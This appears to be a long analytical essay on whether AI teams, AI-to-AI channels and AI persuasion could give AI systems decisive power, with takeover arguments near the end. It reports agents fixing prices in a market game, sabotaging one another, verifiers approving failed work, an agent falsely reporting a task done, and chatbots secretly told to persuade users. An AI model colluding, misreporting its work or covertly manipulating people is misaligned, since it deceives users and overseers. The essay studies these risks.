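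Scores fell most in programming, where the larger model dropped from 82% to 30% on one test. Yang and colleagues traced much of the model's trouble to the step that converts an internal state back into an input, which suited that model poorly. Zou and colleagues had reported 80.5% on the same test with the same model, after tuning their settings. So the method can work, but it is fragile, and a text message would have been safer.

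Some silent messages carry useful content. Zhang and Emu found that messages raised the smaller Qwen model's score on a set of mathematics problems by 15 points. Messages about other problems raised it by 8.3 points, so the remaining 6.7 depended on receiving the right message. On easier problems, receiving any message lowered the score by 6.2 points and the right content raised it by 5.2, so the overall effect looked close to zero. This second result comes from only 100 problems.

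Wu and colleagues then designed a channel that passes their own test. The sender first drafts an answer, and the receiver gets the sender's internal states from that draft. A very small receiver scored 37.5% alone, 78.0% with the right message from a much larger model and 36.4% with the wrong one. The sender had already chosen an answer, so the receiver may often have done little more than copy it. But in other tests, where each model had evidence the other lacked, the pair could do better than either model alone. This method loses much of the time saving because the sender has to write a draft first.

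Rossi and colleagues' CacheBack method provides the best evidence of a practical benefit. The receiver states what it needs to know, and each sender passes on only the relevant parts of its material. In the Wikipedia experiment, this raised the share of fully correct answers from 41% with written reports to 55%, and cut the median time for a batch of questions from 612 seconds to 192. The text agents had seen the same request, so the comparison is fair. However, the advantage may have little to do with silent communication. For anything the senders had read, CacheBack could send the original tokens instead of internal states, which amounts to quoting the relevant passages. Much of the gain could come from quoting instead of summarizing, which people can also do.

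All these experiments used small models, and larger ones might make better use of such messages. Until someone shows that they do, AIs' huge advantage in raw capacity is a reason to expect AI teams to work faster, but not to expect their members to understand each other thousands of times better than people do.

### Learning that lasts

Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, names three processes that he expects to be important between human-level AI and superintelligence: replication, cultural learning and recursive improvement. Replication turns one capable system into a large group, which is practical because training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy. Through cultural learning, members of the group pick up what others have discovered, much as people do. Recursive improvement means using AIs to build better AIs. If Ngo is right, superhuman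 ability could come from a population of systems that each start at human level.

Replication is already routine, but cultural learning is harder because what one instance learns has to outlast the job it was doing. An instance normally works with fixed weights, so whatever it learns on a job is stored only in its cache or working text, and it loses both when the job ends unless somebody saves them. The new channels of 2026 don't change this. Draft-KV and CacheBack both leave the language models' weights unchanged, so a message that helps the receiver with one question doesn't make it better at the next.

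AIs usually pass on what they learn by saving notes for later instances to read. This works well for facts, such as which test keeps failing or how a customer likes reports laid out. It works less well for skills, since reading about how a colleague found a bug teaches less than having found many. Notes also take up space in the context window that the task needs, so as they accumulate, someone has to decide which ones are worth reading.

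Developers can also retrain a model on records of its work and update every copy with the result. In 2025, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, described doing this for the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The model learned from whether users accepted or rejected its suggestions, and the company released new versions several times a day. For this skill, every copy learned from every user within hours, which no human profession can match. But the task was narrow and the feedback immediate, unlike in research or management. Retraining on one kind of work can also erode other skills, and any uncaught mistake reaches every copy at once.

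So AIs do learn lasting things from use, but mostly in batches that a developer chooses and runs, not continuously in each instance. Even so, a new generation of AIs arrives within hours or months instead of decades.

Ownership also limits how much knowledge AIs can pool. Rival companies don't give each other their weights, and business customers often forbid developers to train on their data. Two hospitals may use identical copies of a model, each processing cases that would help the other, without any information passing between them. Fu and colleagues suggest that models could protect privacy by exchanging caches instead of text. That seems optimistic, because one stage of Draft-KV's training teaches the receiver to reconstruct the sender's text from the transmitted states alone.

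## Do teams of AI agents coordinate better than teams of people?

The best evidence that AI agents can coordinate comes from mathematics, where teams of up to 1,000 agents finished projects in 2026 that would have taken people years. The agents worked through shared files and written notes, without sharing their internal states. The two leading projects each translated a known proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Proofs written for people leave out whatever an expert can fill in, so translating a long one takes enormous labor.

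### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project to write a proof in Lean. He had a five-year grant for the work, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. In September 2026, Anthropic published a complete Lean proof that dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days.

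The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that researchers at Columbia University had built. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia group involved, describes its key idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs. The agents used it as follows:

1. An agent that can't prove a statement directly splits it into smaller statements from which it would follow.
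2. Prove2Me records which statements depend on which.
3. Other agents look up which unproved statements are ready to work on, and choose one.
4. Each statement and each proof has its own file, so agents don't overwrite each other's work.

One researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told the agents which parts to treat as urgent.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents later reproduced the result without Prove2Me or a researcher steering them. One agent split up the work and assigned it to the other 999. The agents claimed tasks, left notes and logged results in a shared database, and sent finished proofs to a common repository, where an automatic grader checked them.

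| | First proof | Second proof |
|---|---|---|
| **Published** | September 2026 | November 2026 |
| **Agents** | Dozens | 1,000 |
| **Time** | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| **Text the agents wrote** | About 6 billion tokens | About 2 billion tokens |
| **Length of the proof** | 13 million lines | About 1.9 million lines |

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 per million output tokens. At that price, the text the agents wrote in the second run would cost about $80,000, and the text they read would cost extra.

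The second team was about nine times as fast, but it also had a newer model and a head start, so we can't tell how much the extra agents contributed. People gave the second team 59 milestones to prove on the way to the theorem, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 smaller results that the first team had already proved. The run is strong evidence that agents can organize themselves to carry out a plan. It is weaker evidence that they could have made the plan, because choosing good milestones is a large part of planning a long proof.

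### The enormous theorem

The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. According to Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents that wrote the whole proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, in 24 days. The Lean version is 43.1 million lines long.

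People seem to have done more in the classification project than in either Fermat project. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors and includes the blueprint they gave the agents at the start. A Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), says the system split the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. The project also found a false claim in a 1986 proof of one component, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Axiom worked with two veterans of the classification, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, on a new theorem to fill the gap. This gap was the most serious of 34 notable places where the Lean version had to depart from the published proof.

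### What the proof checker contributes

The first Fermat proof uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems. If each had a 99.9% chance of being right and nobody checked them, about 30 would be wrong, and the chance of no errors would be about one in 7 trillion. Lean checks each proof, so an agent that submits a faulty one finds out and tries again. An agent that succeeds only once in ten attempts wastes a lot of computing, but its failed attempts never enter the finished proof.

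The checker also lets agents work together without having to trust one another. An agent can use another's theorem without reading the proof or knowing anything about who wrote it, as long as it reads what the theorem states. Human mathematicians usually have to take more on trust, which is how a false claim could stay in the literature on the classification for forty years.

Lean can check that a proof is correct, but not that the theorem is stated as intended, so Anthropic used another program to confirm that the final statement matched the one in Lean's main mathematical library. It also can't check whether a correct step helps to solve the problem. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a public attempt on P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. After about twenty hours, 117 agents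 had 457 checked results, but Maier saw no sign that these had brought an answer closer. The Fermat and classification teams, by contrast, were working from proofs that people had already found.

### Teams without a checker

In most work there is nothing like Lean, and teams of agents often do worse than a single agent.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of coding agents on 652 tasks. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same software, and the features were compatible but usually required changes to overlapping code. The agents could message each other at any time but couldn't see each other's work. Across five models, pairs succeeded about 30% less often than a single agent assigned both features. The pairs using GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the single agent's rate.

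The agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages, which reduced clashing edits but didn't significantly raise the success rate. In one case, two agents agreed exactly which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use.

Whether a team helps depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark, keeping the tools, instructions and total computing budget the same. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. On planning tasks, where each step limits the next, every kind of team scored lower than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. These are relative changes, so if a single agent scored 30%, an 80.8% gain would bring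 the score to about 54% and a 70% drop would bring it to 9%.

The fixed budget makes this a fair test of efficiency, but it understates what teams can do in practice. Four agents sharing one agent's budget can each do less thinking than one agent working alone, whereas a company with a valuable problem can pay for a larger budget. Kim and Gu's team also found that adding agents tended to worsen results when a single agent could solve more than 45% of a task set. Their statistical model explains only about 37% of the variation in results, so the 45% threshold is at best a rule of thumb.

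*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Mert Cemri and colleagues, sorts the failures in about 1,600 records of AI teams at work into 14 types, including agents misunderstanding one another and failing to check results properly.

A team of AI agents can do worse with a bad verifier than with none. Kim, Kim and colleagues' *TeamBench* (2026) tests teams in which a planner reads the requirements, an executor writes the code and a verifier decides whether it passes. The software blocks each agent from doing another's job. When verifiers gave a verdict on work that failed an automatic test, they approved it 49% of the time, or 22% if cases without a verdict count as not approved. In a separate comparison using one model, removing the verifier raised the average score by 5.5 points. Some verifiers approved work without looking at the evidence, or repeated the executor's claim to have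 finished.

On average, the full team in that comparison did about as well as a single agent. It scored 15.7 points higher than the single agent on the fifth of tasks where that agent had scored lowest, and 7 to 10 points lower on the easiest three-fifths. Some of this pattern may be luck. If a single agent happens to do badly on a task, the next attempt will usually score higher, even if another single agent makes it.

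### Where the effort goes

A team of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk, or 6 pairs for four agents and 499,500 for a thousand. The second Fermat team avoided these conversations by having every agent write to one database, so an agent could look up what it needed without asking 999 others.

In a small CooperBench experiment on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent added another feature that had to work, some of this fall is to be expected. Assuming each feature was equally likely to work, independently of the others, a 68.6% success rate for two features implies about 57% for three and 47% for four. The actual rates were much lower, which suggests that the agents also got in each other's way.

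Information also gets lost when one agent hands work to another. *TeamBench* found that the planners' messages included 79% of the critical details in the requirements, but only 24% appeared in the commands that the executors ran. The true loss is probably smaller, because an executor can act on a detail without repeating it. A single agent doesn't have this problem, since whatever it has read is still in its context while it works.

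Errors then pass from one agent to the next. If ten agents work in sequence and each has a 95% chance of doing its part correctly, the whole job has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of being right. According to Kim and colleagues, mistakes multiplied 17.2 times in teams whose members worked separately, but 4.4 times in teams with a coordinator that checked their work before combining it.

Agents also fail to act on what their partners say. Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failed attempts. In 42%, an agent had clearly explained its plan and its partner carried on as though it hadn't. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. One said it would add a check at particular lines and later reported the job done, but the check was missing from the merged code. Poor communication accounted for the remaining 26%. The researchers suspect that training is partly responsible, because developers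 teach models to be wary of claims they can't verify. That caution is sensible with strangers, but it makes it harder to cooperate with a teammate whose work the model can't see.

Even a team that communicates perfectly can do little to speed up work that has to happen in order. If a fifth of a job can't be divided, no number of helpers can make it more than five times as fast. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports on FormaTheoria, a system led by researchers at Tsinghua University that has put several theorems from the classification into Lean. It runs independent tasks side by side but makes any change that could affect the whole project one at a time. Working in parallel made it 4.2 times as fast.

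### Copies make the same mistakes

People often improve a decision by asking several judges and following the majority. Suppose that three judges are each wrong 20% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is wrong when exactly two of them err or when all three do:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 10.4%.

If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, so two extra judges don't help. Copies of one AI model probably fall somewhere in between. The middle column below assumes that the copies all give the same answer to half the questions and judge the other half independently.

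| Number of judges | Independent errors | Same answer on half the questions | Always the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.4% | 15.2% | 20% |
| 11 | 1.2% | 10.6% | 20% |
| 1,000 | Almost 0% | 10.0% | 20% |

With partly shared errors, the benefit of adding judges soon runs out. A thousand copies are barely better than eleven.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives examples of how similarly copies can behave. When 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, 18 named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents sharing a system with limited capacity all kept sending requests to get their own jobs processed. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

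Similarity can also make coordination easier, though not always for purposes people want. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a market game where each sold the same product and tried to maximize its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's public prices to the penny. Thinking alike helps agents when they should all make the same choice, but hurts when they need to make different choices or catch each other's errors.

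Using different models in a team should help, but different models still share some mistakes. In 2025, Nikhil Garg and colleagues found that when two language models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. In *TeamBench*, a team with a planner from Google and an executor and verifier from Anthropic passed 26.7% of tasks at about half the cost of an all-Anthropic team, which passed 22.7%. The difference in pass rates could easily be chance, since there were only 25 tasks and the rankings shifted from run to run.

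### Are newer models better teammates?

CooperBench tested models from 2025. Later experiments used different tasks, so they can't show exactly how much has changed, but they do suggest progress.

Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building an online fantasy game. Teams of the older Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, proposed hundreds of changes and merged few of them into the shared code. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents worked on shared files and also merged their changes reliably. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the models built bad games.

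Anthropic also gave groups of four agents a decision to make, such as whom to hire. The facts all four knew favored the wrong option, and the facts favoring the right one were divided among them. Groups of Mythos 5, the strongest model in the test, chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Mythos 5 was also much better at settling conflicts. When three agents were each told to rewrite the same program in a different language, agents of every model began by sabotaging each other, but Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs.

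Teams of AI agents can already beat separate agents at some practical work. Forty-five Mythos Preview agents that shared a forum found 266 security flaws in 15 software projects, while agents working alone found 21. But the team used about four times as many tokens and could choose where to search. The two groups were about equally efficient in the parts of the code that both searched. The team also missed 9 of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found.

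Agents that work for different people still coordinate poorly. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) had agents share things like a computing budget, a clinic's calendar or a group food order. Across five frontier models and 77 scenarios, groups did worse in every setting when each person had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. For group orders and bookings, the single agent met a particular user's request about twice as often as separate agents did. Naming a leader and stating priorities clearly helped agents share a budget, and making them read their messages before ordering fixed some of the food orders.

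### What about teams of people?

None of these experiments shows that AI teams coordinate worse than human ones. Khatua and colleagues say that human teams, unlike their AI pairs, usually get more done when someone joins, but they didn't test any people. Human pairs might also have struggled if they couldn't see each other's code. Software engineers have a saying, Brooks's law, that adding people to a late project makes it later.

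*TeamBench* comes closest to a direct comparison. In a pilot study, people worked under the same rules as the agents, and 11 of the sessions had teams of three. The human teams took a median of 26 minutes, compared with 11 for people working alone, and spent much of their effort passing on information that a teammate lacked. Of 32 survey responses, 14 cited missing information as a cause of failure and only 4 cited poor checking, which was a major weakness of the AI teams. That may reflect a real difference, but people wouldn't report errors they hadn't noticed. Eleven sessions are also far too few to say which kind of team is better.

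Some evidence suggests that groups of people and groups of AIs fail in similar ways when each member has only some of the facts. A 2012 review by Li Lu and colleagues found that human groups were about eight times less likely to reach the right answer under these conditions than when everyone had all the facts. In 2025, *HiddenBench*, by Yuxuan Li and colleagues, reported that groups of GPT-4.1 agents had similar difficulties. Mythos 5 agents may now do better than most human groups, but the human and AI studies used different questions, so nobody can tell by comparing them.

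AI teams look better when compared with people on the mathematical projects. Fifteen people took six years to put one major theorem from the classification, the Feit–Thompson theorem, into a proof assistant. FormaTheoria did that and more in seven months, according to 韩. But it had better tools, and the human version had been public for more than a decade. Axiom's 24 days are even harder to compare with the decades mathematicians spent on the classification, because the mathematicians had to discover the proof.

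Finishing sooner also doesn't prove better coordination. Suppose that one agent does the work of ten people, and that a team of 1,000 agents wastes 90% of its effort on duplication and misunderstandings. The team still gets as much done as 1,000 people who waste no effort. Ten people who waste only 20% of their effort coordinate far better but do the work of only eight. To compare coordination, researchers would have to give human and AI teams the same tasks, tools and information, also test each member alone, and measure how much each team gained or lost by working together.

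## How much influence does better communication with people give an AI?

An AI without a body or legal rights can do a lot on a computer, but it needs people to act for it in most other things. How well it communicates with people may therefore matter as much as how well its copies communicate with each other. Most of the research on this is about persuasion. In text conversations with strangers, AI is already more persuasive than the best human persuaders that researchers have tested.

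### Champions and canvassers

This lead is recent. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier studies that compared how persuasive messages by AI and by people were, and found almost no difference on average. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against much stronger human persuaders, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

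In most of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group discussed a non-political topic. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

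| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Debaters practiced against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but this coaching didn't significantly improve their results.

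The AI's advantage came mainly from how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. So an AI that argues no better than a champion debater at the same pace can still win by communicating faster, which is the kind of advantage a slightly superhuman AI would have. The rules may have exaggerated this advantage, though, because the human persuaders couldn't paste in text or type while waiting for a reply. A real campaign could give its staff a library of prepared answers.

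In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, they gave 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser, so the AI was more than three times as effective. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the AI clearly raised more. The sums were tiny, though, and the canvassers weren't working face to face as they usually do.

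### What makes a model persuasive?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by the same group, examined what makes one model more persuasive than another. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence increased the effect by 27% compared with just telling it to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point.

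In the study's most successful training method, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies each time, and a second model picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This raised a small open-weight model's effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. By contrast, using ten times as much computing power to train a model added only about 1.6 points. If this pattern holds for newer models, a somewhat more intelligent AI would be only a little more persuasive in any one conversation, and people with modest resources could build a rival nearly as persuasive.

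Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. With the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, 29.7% of the factual claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. The false claims were probably a side effect of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. In the 2026 experiments, people's sense that a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false.

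### Eight weeks of hints

All these participants had agreed to a long conversation and were paid for it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when an AI has to wait for a chance to persuade. They built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 voters in three US states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

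For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other participants used the ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as the eight weeks of covert persuasion (0.034). Support for paying everyone $1,500 a month changed by 21 percentage points with the open conversation and by 1 point with covert persuasion. The 1-point change was not statistically significant, though the 0.034 shift on the full opinion scale just was.

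One reason for the difference is that the covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, a third of its users had seen a mention, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested conversation topics to give the chatbot more chances to bring up the subject. Even then, 40% of its users never saw a mention.

But rarity explains only part of the gap. Assignment to the covert group raised the share of people who received at least one of the intended arguments by 51 percentage points. If only those people could have changed their minds, the average effect on them was about 0.034/0.51 = 0.067 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert chatbot also wrote less about basic income, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open one. A smaller effect from less text fits the evidence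 that the volume of information matters.

Timing also exaggerates the contrast, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately but the effect of most covert mentions days or weeks later. Among people whose chatbot had an opening for a covert mention in the day before the survey, the estimated effect on those it reached was 0.14 standard deviations. Velez and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the data, so it is only suggestive.

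A side experiment helps separate the effect of secrecy from that of inattention. The researchers paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, and for half of them the chatbot had hidden instructions to present social media favorably. Opinion moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. Hidden persuasion can therefore work when people are paying attention to the subject. Participants in the open conversation about basic income also changed their minds, even though they recognized that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Consent seems to matter mainly because people who agree to discuss something pay attention to it.

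People rarely give chatbots that kind of attention on politics. In one week of September 2026, only about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting. A chatbot that kept bringing up politics would risk losing users, and even the restrained one in this experiment made people slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But people often ask chatbots for advice about work or money, and in those conversations they are already paying attention. The experiment provides little evidence about how far an AI could steer someone who has asked it what to do.

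### Do people stay persuaded?

Most of the effect fades within months. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from their newer policy experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

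If the 21-point shift on basic income faded at the same rate, about 3 points would remain by then. An AI that people talked to every day could perhaps renew the effect, but nobody has tested repeated long conversations. The covert experiment found no clear build-up over eight weeks, though the doses were very small.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with AI could make people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but could not make them more confident. It may therefore be easier for an AI to create doubt about a policy than to build committed support for one.

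### From opinions to institutions

Even a lasting change of opinion may not change what a government or company does. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI could get people to sign real petitions and donate money, but that its effects on what people thought and on what they did were uncorrelated, so experiments that measure only opinions are a poor guide to what people will do. None of these experiments tried to change what an institution does. Evidence on that has to come from real cases, where it is harder to establish what caused a change.

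OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign that used ChatGPT. The Russian operators ran a research center in Latin America whose local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026), the operators also spread a fake recording during protests in Bolivia of a state water company employee saying the government was about to cut off La Paz's water. The government denied the claim. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets, but their social media comments attracted little attention.

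OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6, where 6 means that a campaign led to a policy response or other concrete action. None of the five it exposed in May 2024 scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). OpenAI gave the Iranian campaign a 4 and the Russian one a 5, the first it has considered high-impact. So these campaigns no longer always have a small reach. But although a denial shows that officials took a story seriously, it is weak evidence of how many people believed it.

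It is also unclear how much AI contributed. Employees wrote much of the Russian center's published material. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that OpenAI thought both campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with some of the work made easier. Reaching an audience remained difficult. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (NPR, 2026) notes that operators reached more people by placing stories in established media than through fake social media accounts. A new AI persuader would also find it difficult to reach an audience, however good its arguments were.

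A case from California comes closer to showing an effect on an institution. In June 2025, the air quality regulator for the Los Angeles area voted 7–5 against rules to phase out gas heaters. It had received more than 20,000 opposing comments generated through CiviClick, an advocacy platform that uses AI, according to a Los Angeles Times report carried by Government Technology. Takemura reports that environmental and health advocates want an investigation into whether much of the opposition was fake.

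The rules would have passed if two members had voted differently, so the comments could have been decisive. But Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* says that board members cited the cost to property owners and the strain on the electric grid, and they might have voted the same way without the comments. If the comments did matter, they may have worked by making opposition look more widespread than it was, without changing anyone's opinion of gas heaters.

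An AI might also get further by persuading a few powerful people than by persuading the public, much as Cortés gained an army through deals with local rulers. We can't judge from the experiments how well this would work, because their participants were strangers to the persuader and had little at stake. A minister or chief executive has advisers and may lose their job over a bad decision.

### Would rivals and wary audiences cancel it out?

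Persuaders usually have opponents, who could probably afford a persuasive model too, since a small model can become a strong persuader with the right training. If two campaigns used equally good models to reach the same voters, their effects might largely cancel. None of the experiments on policy opinions tested this, because each persuader argued without a rival in the conversation.

Rivalry between campaigns gives less protection if both sides depend on the same few AI companies. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these companies could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Competing campaigns might also use models that share a bias on something neither campaign cares about, such as how far to trust AI systems, so neither would have a reason to correct it.

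Wariness gives people some protection against AI persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), Reed Orchinik and David Rand found that people were harder to persuade after a short warning that models can be biased and may have instructions to manipulate them. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports a similar benefit from an exercise in which people play the part of a language model in training.

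But knowing that a message comes from an AI doesn't necessarily make people wary. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which people were more open to an opposing view when they thought an AI had written it. Refusing to talk may protect people more than this knowledge does, since outside a study anyone who objects can close the chat. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, note that most studies measure persuasion when participants have to see the messages, and ignore whether people consider such outreach legitimate.

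## Can the jump from apes to humans happen a second time?

Suppose that language and cumulative culture did give humans most of their power over other animals. Some writers see this as a reason to expect less from AI, because a species can acquire language only once. Their argument runs:

1. Other animals have no complex language or cumulative culture, and humans have both.
2. This step from none to some explains most of the difference in power between humans and apes. The intelligence gap explains much less.
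3. Nobody can take a step from none to some twice. AI can only improve on the language and culture that people already have.
4. So AI will not surpass people by as much as people surpass apes.

*How Smart Are Humans?*, an essay its author labels "free speculation", gives a rough number for the second premise. It considers the possibility that humans have an innate ability to use complex language, which every other species lacks, and are otherwise perhaps 1.5 times as intelligent as other primates. The author thinks this fits everything we observe, and suspects that orangutans with language would eventually outcompete humans without it. If the hypothesis is right, spaceflight doesn't prove that human minds are vastly better than ape minds, and AI may give us "AI geniuses, but not AI gods". The 1.5 is only an illustration, as AI Impacts notes that no general measure of performance is meaningful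 across all possible minds.

Magnus Vinding argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020) that humans have taken two steps that can't be repeated. Symbolic language took people from having no physics to predicting the planets' movements accurately, and later physics can only improve those predictions slightly. Cumulative technology took people from harvesting no energy, except by digesting food, to using hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. Vinding places both leaps between early and modern humans, and credits them to culture as much as biology. A better brain in a single machine would therefore achieve much less by itself than the comparison with chimpanzees suggests, and Vinding thinks it unlikely that one AI will suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world.

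*Limits to Learning* goes further and puts the difference in individual intelligence between humans and chimpanzees at "small to none". It argues that no mind can get far beyond the data available to it. The program AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human experience at the board game Go within days, but only because it could create unlimited practice by playing against itself. An AI can't practice taking over the world this way, so it would probably fail conspicuously before it succeeded. This is a good reason to doubt that a single AI could plan a takeover by thought alone, but the argument is weaker for a large group of AIs, because the essay also holds that groups collect data far more effectively than individuals.

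### Unrepeatable doesn't mean small

The third premise is true almost by definition, but it leaves open how much room for improvement remains. Someone can go from no money to one dollar only once, yet going from one dollar to a million makes far more difference.

Vinding's example of energy has the same problem. A human body runs on about 100 watts, and the average person now uses roughly 2,300 watts from other sources. The Earth receives about 9,000 times as much power from the Sun as humanity uses. Capturing even 1% of it would multiply our energy supply by 90, which is a larger increase than the one since our ancestors had only food for energy. Biology is similar. Natural selection can only be discovered once, but Darwin's discovery cured very few people, and most of biology's practical power came from later refinements.

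The farming and industrial revolutions are a more direct counterexample. People had been talking for tens of thousands of years when farming began, yet Hanson estimates that each revolution sped up economic growth more than a hundredfold. Vinding could reply that both were part of the same long step. But if one step can take that long and include two revolutions, we have no particular reason to think it is over.

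There are also reasons to doubt the first premise. *Per reductionism, nothing should be fundamentally incomprehensible or fundamentally beyond reckoning* agrees that language let knowledge accumulate in a new way, but describes the accumulation as continuous, without any new all-or-nothing property. The experiments in which bumblebees and chimpanzees learned skills they had not invented also make the difference between humans and other animals less sharp.

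A commenter on *How Smart Are Humans?* challenges the second premise by asking whether a monkey with perfect communication, but no other improvement, could learn calculus. If it couldn't, we can't treat language as an extra that evolution added to an otherwise ordinary primate mind. Cantlon and Piantadosi hold a similar view, that language followed from a doubling of the brain's capacity for information. Such a doubling can happen again, unlike the step from having no language to having some.

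### Is language a crude channel?

In the main reply to the argument, another commenter on the same essay accepts that humans owe their advantage to sharing knowledge and concludes that AI's advantage should be larger. An AI can be copied with everything it knows, whereas human teachers rarely bring a student up to the level of an unusually accomplished person. Two AIs might also combine their ideas by merging, without the explanations and misunderstandings that occur between people.

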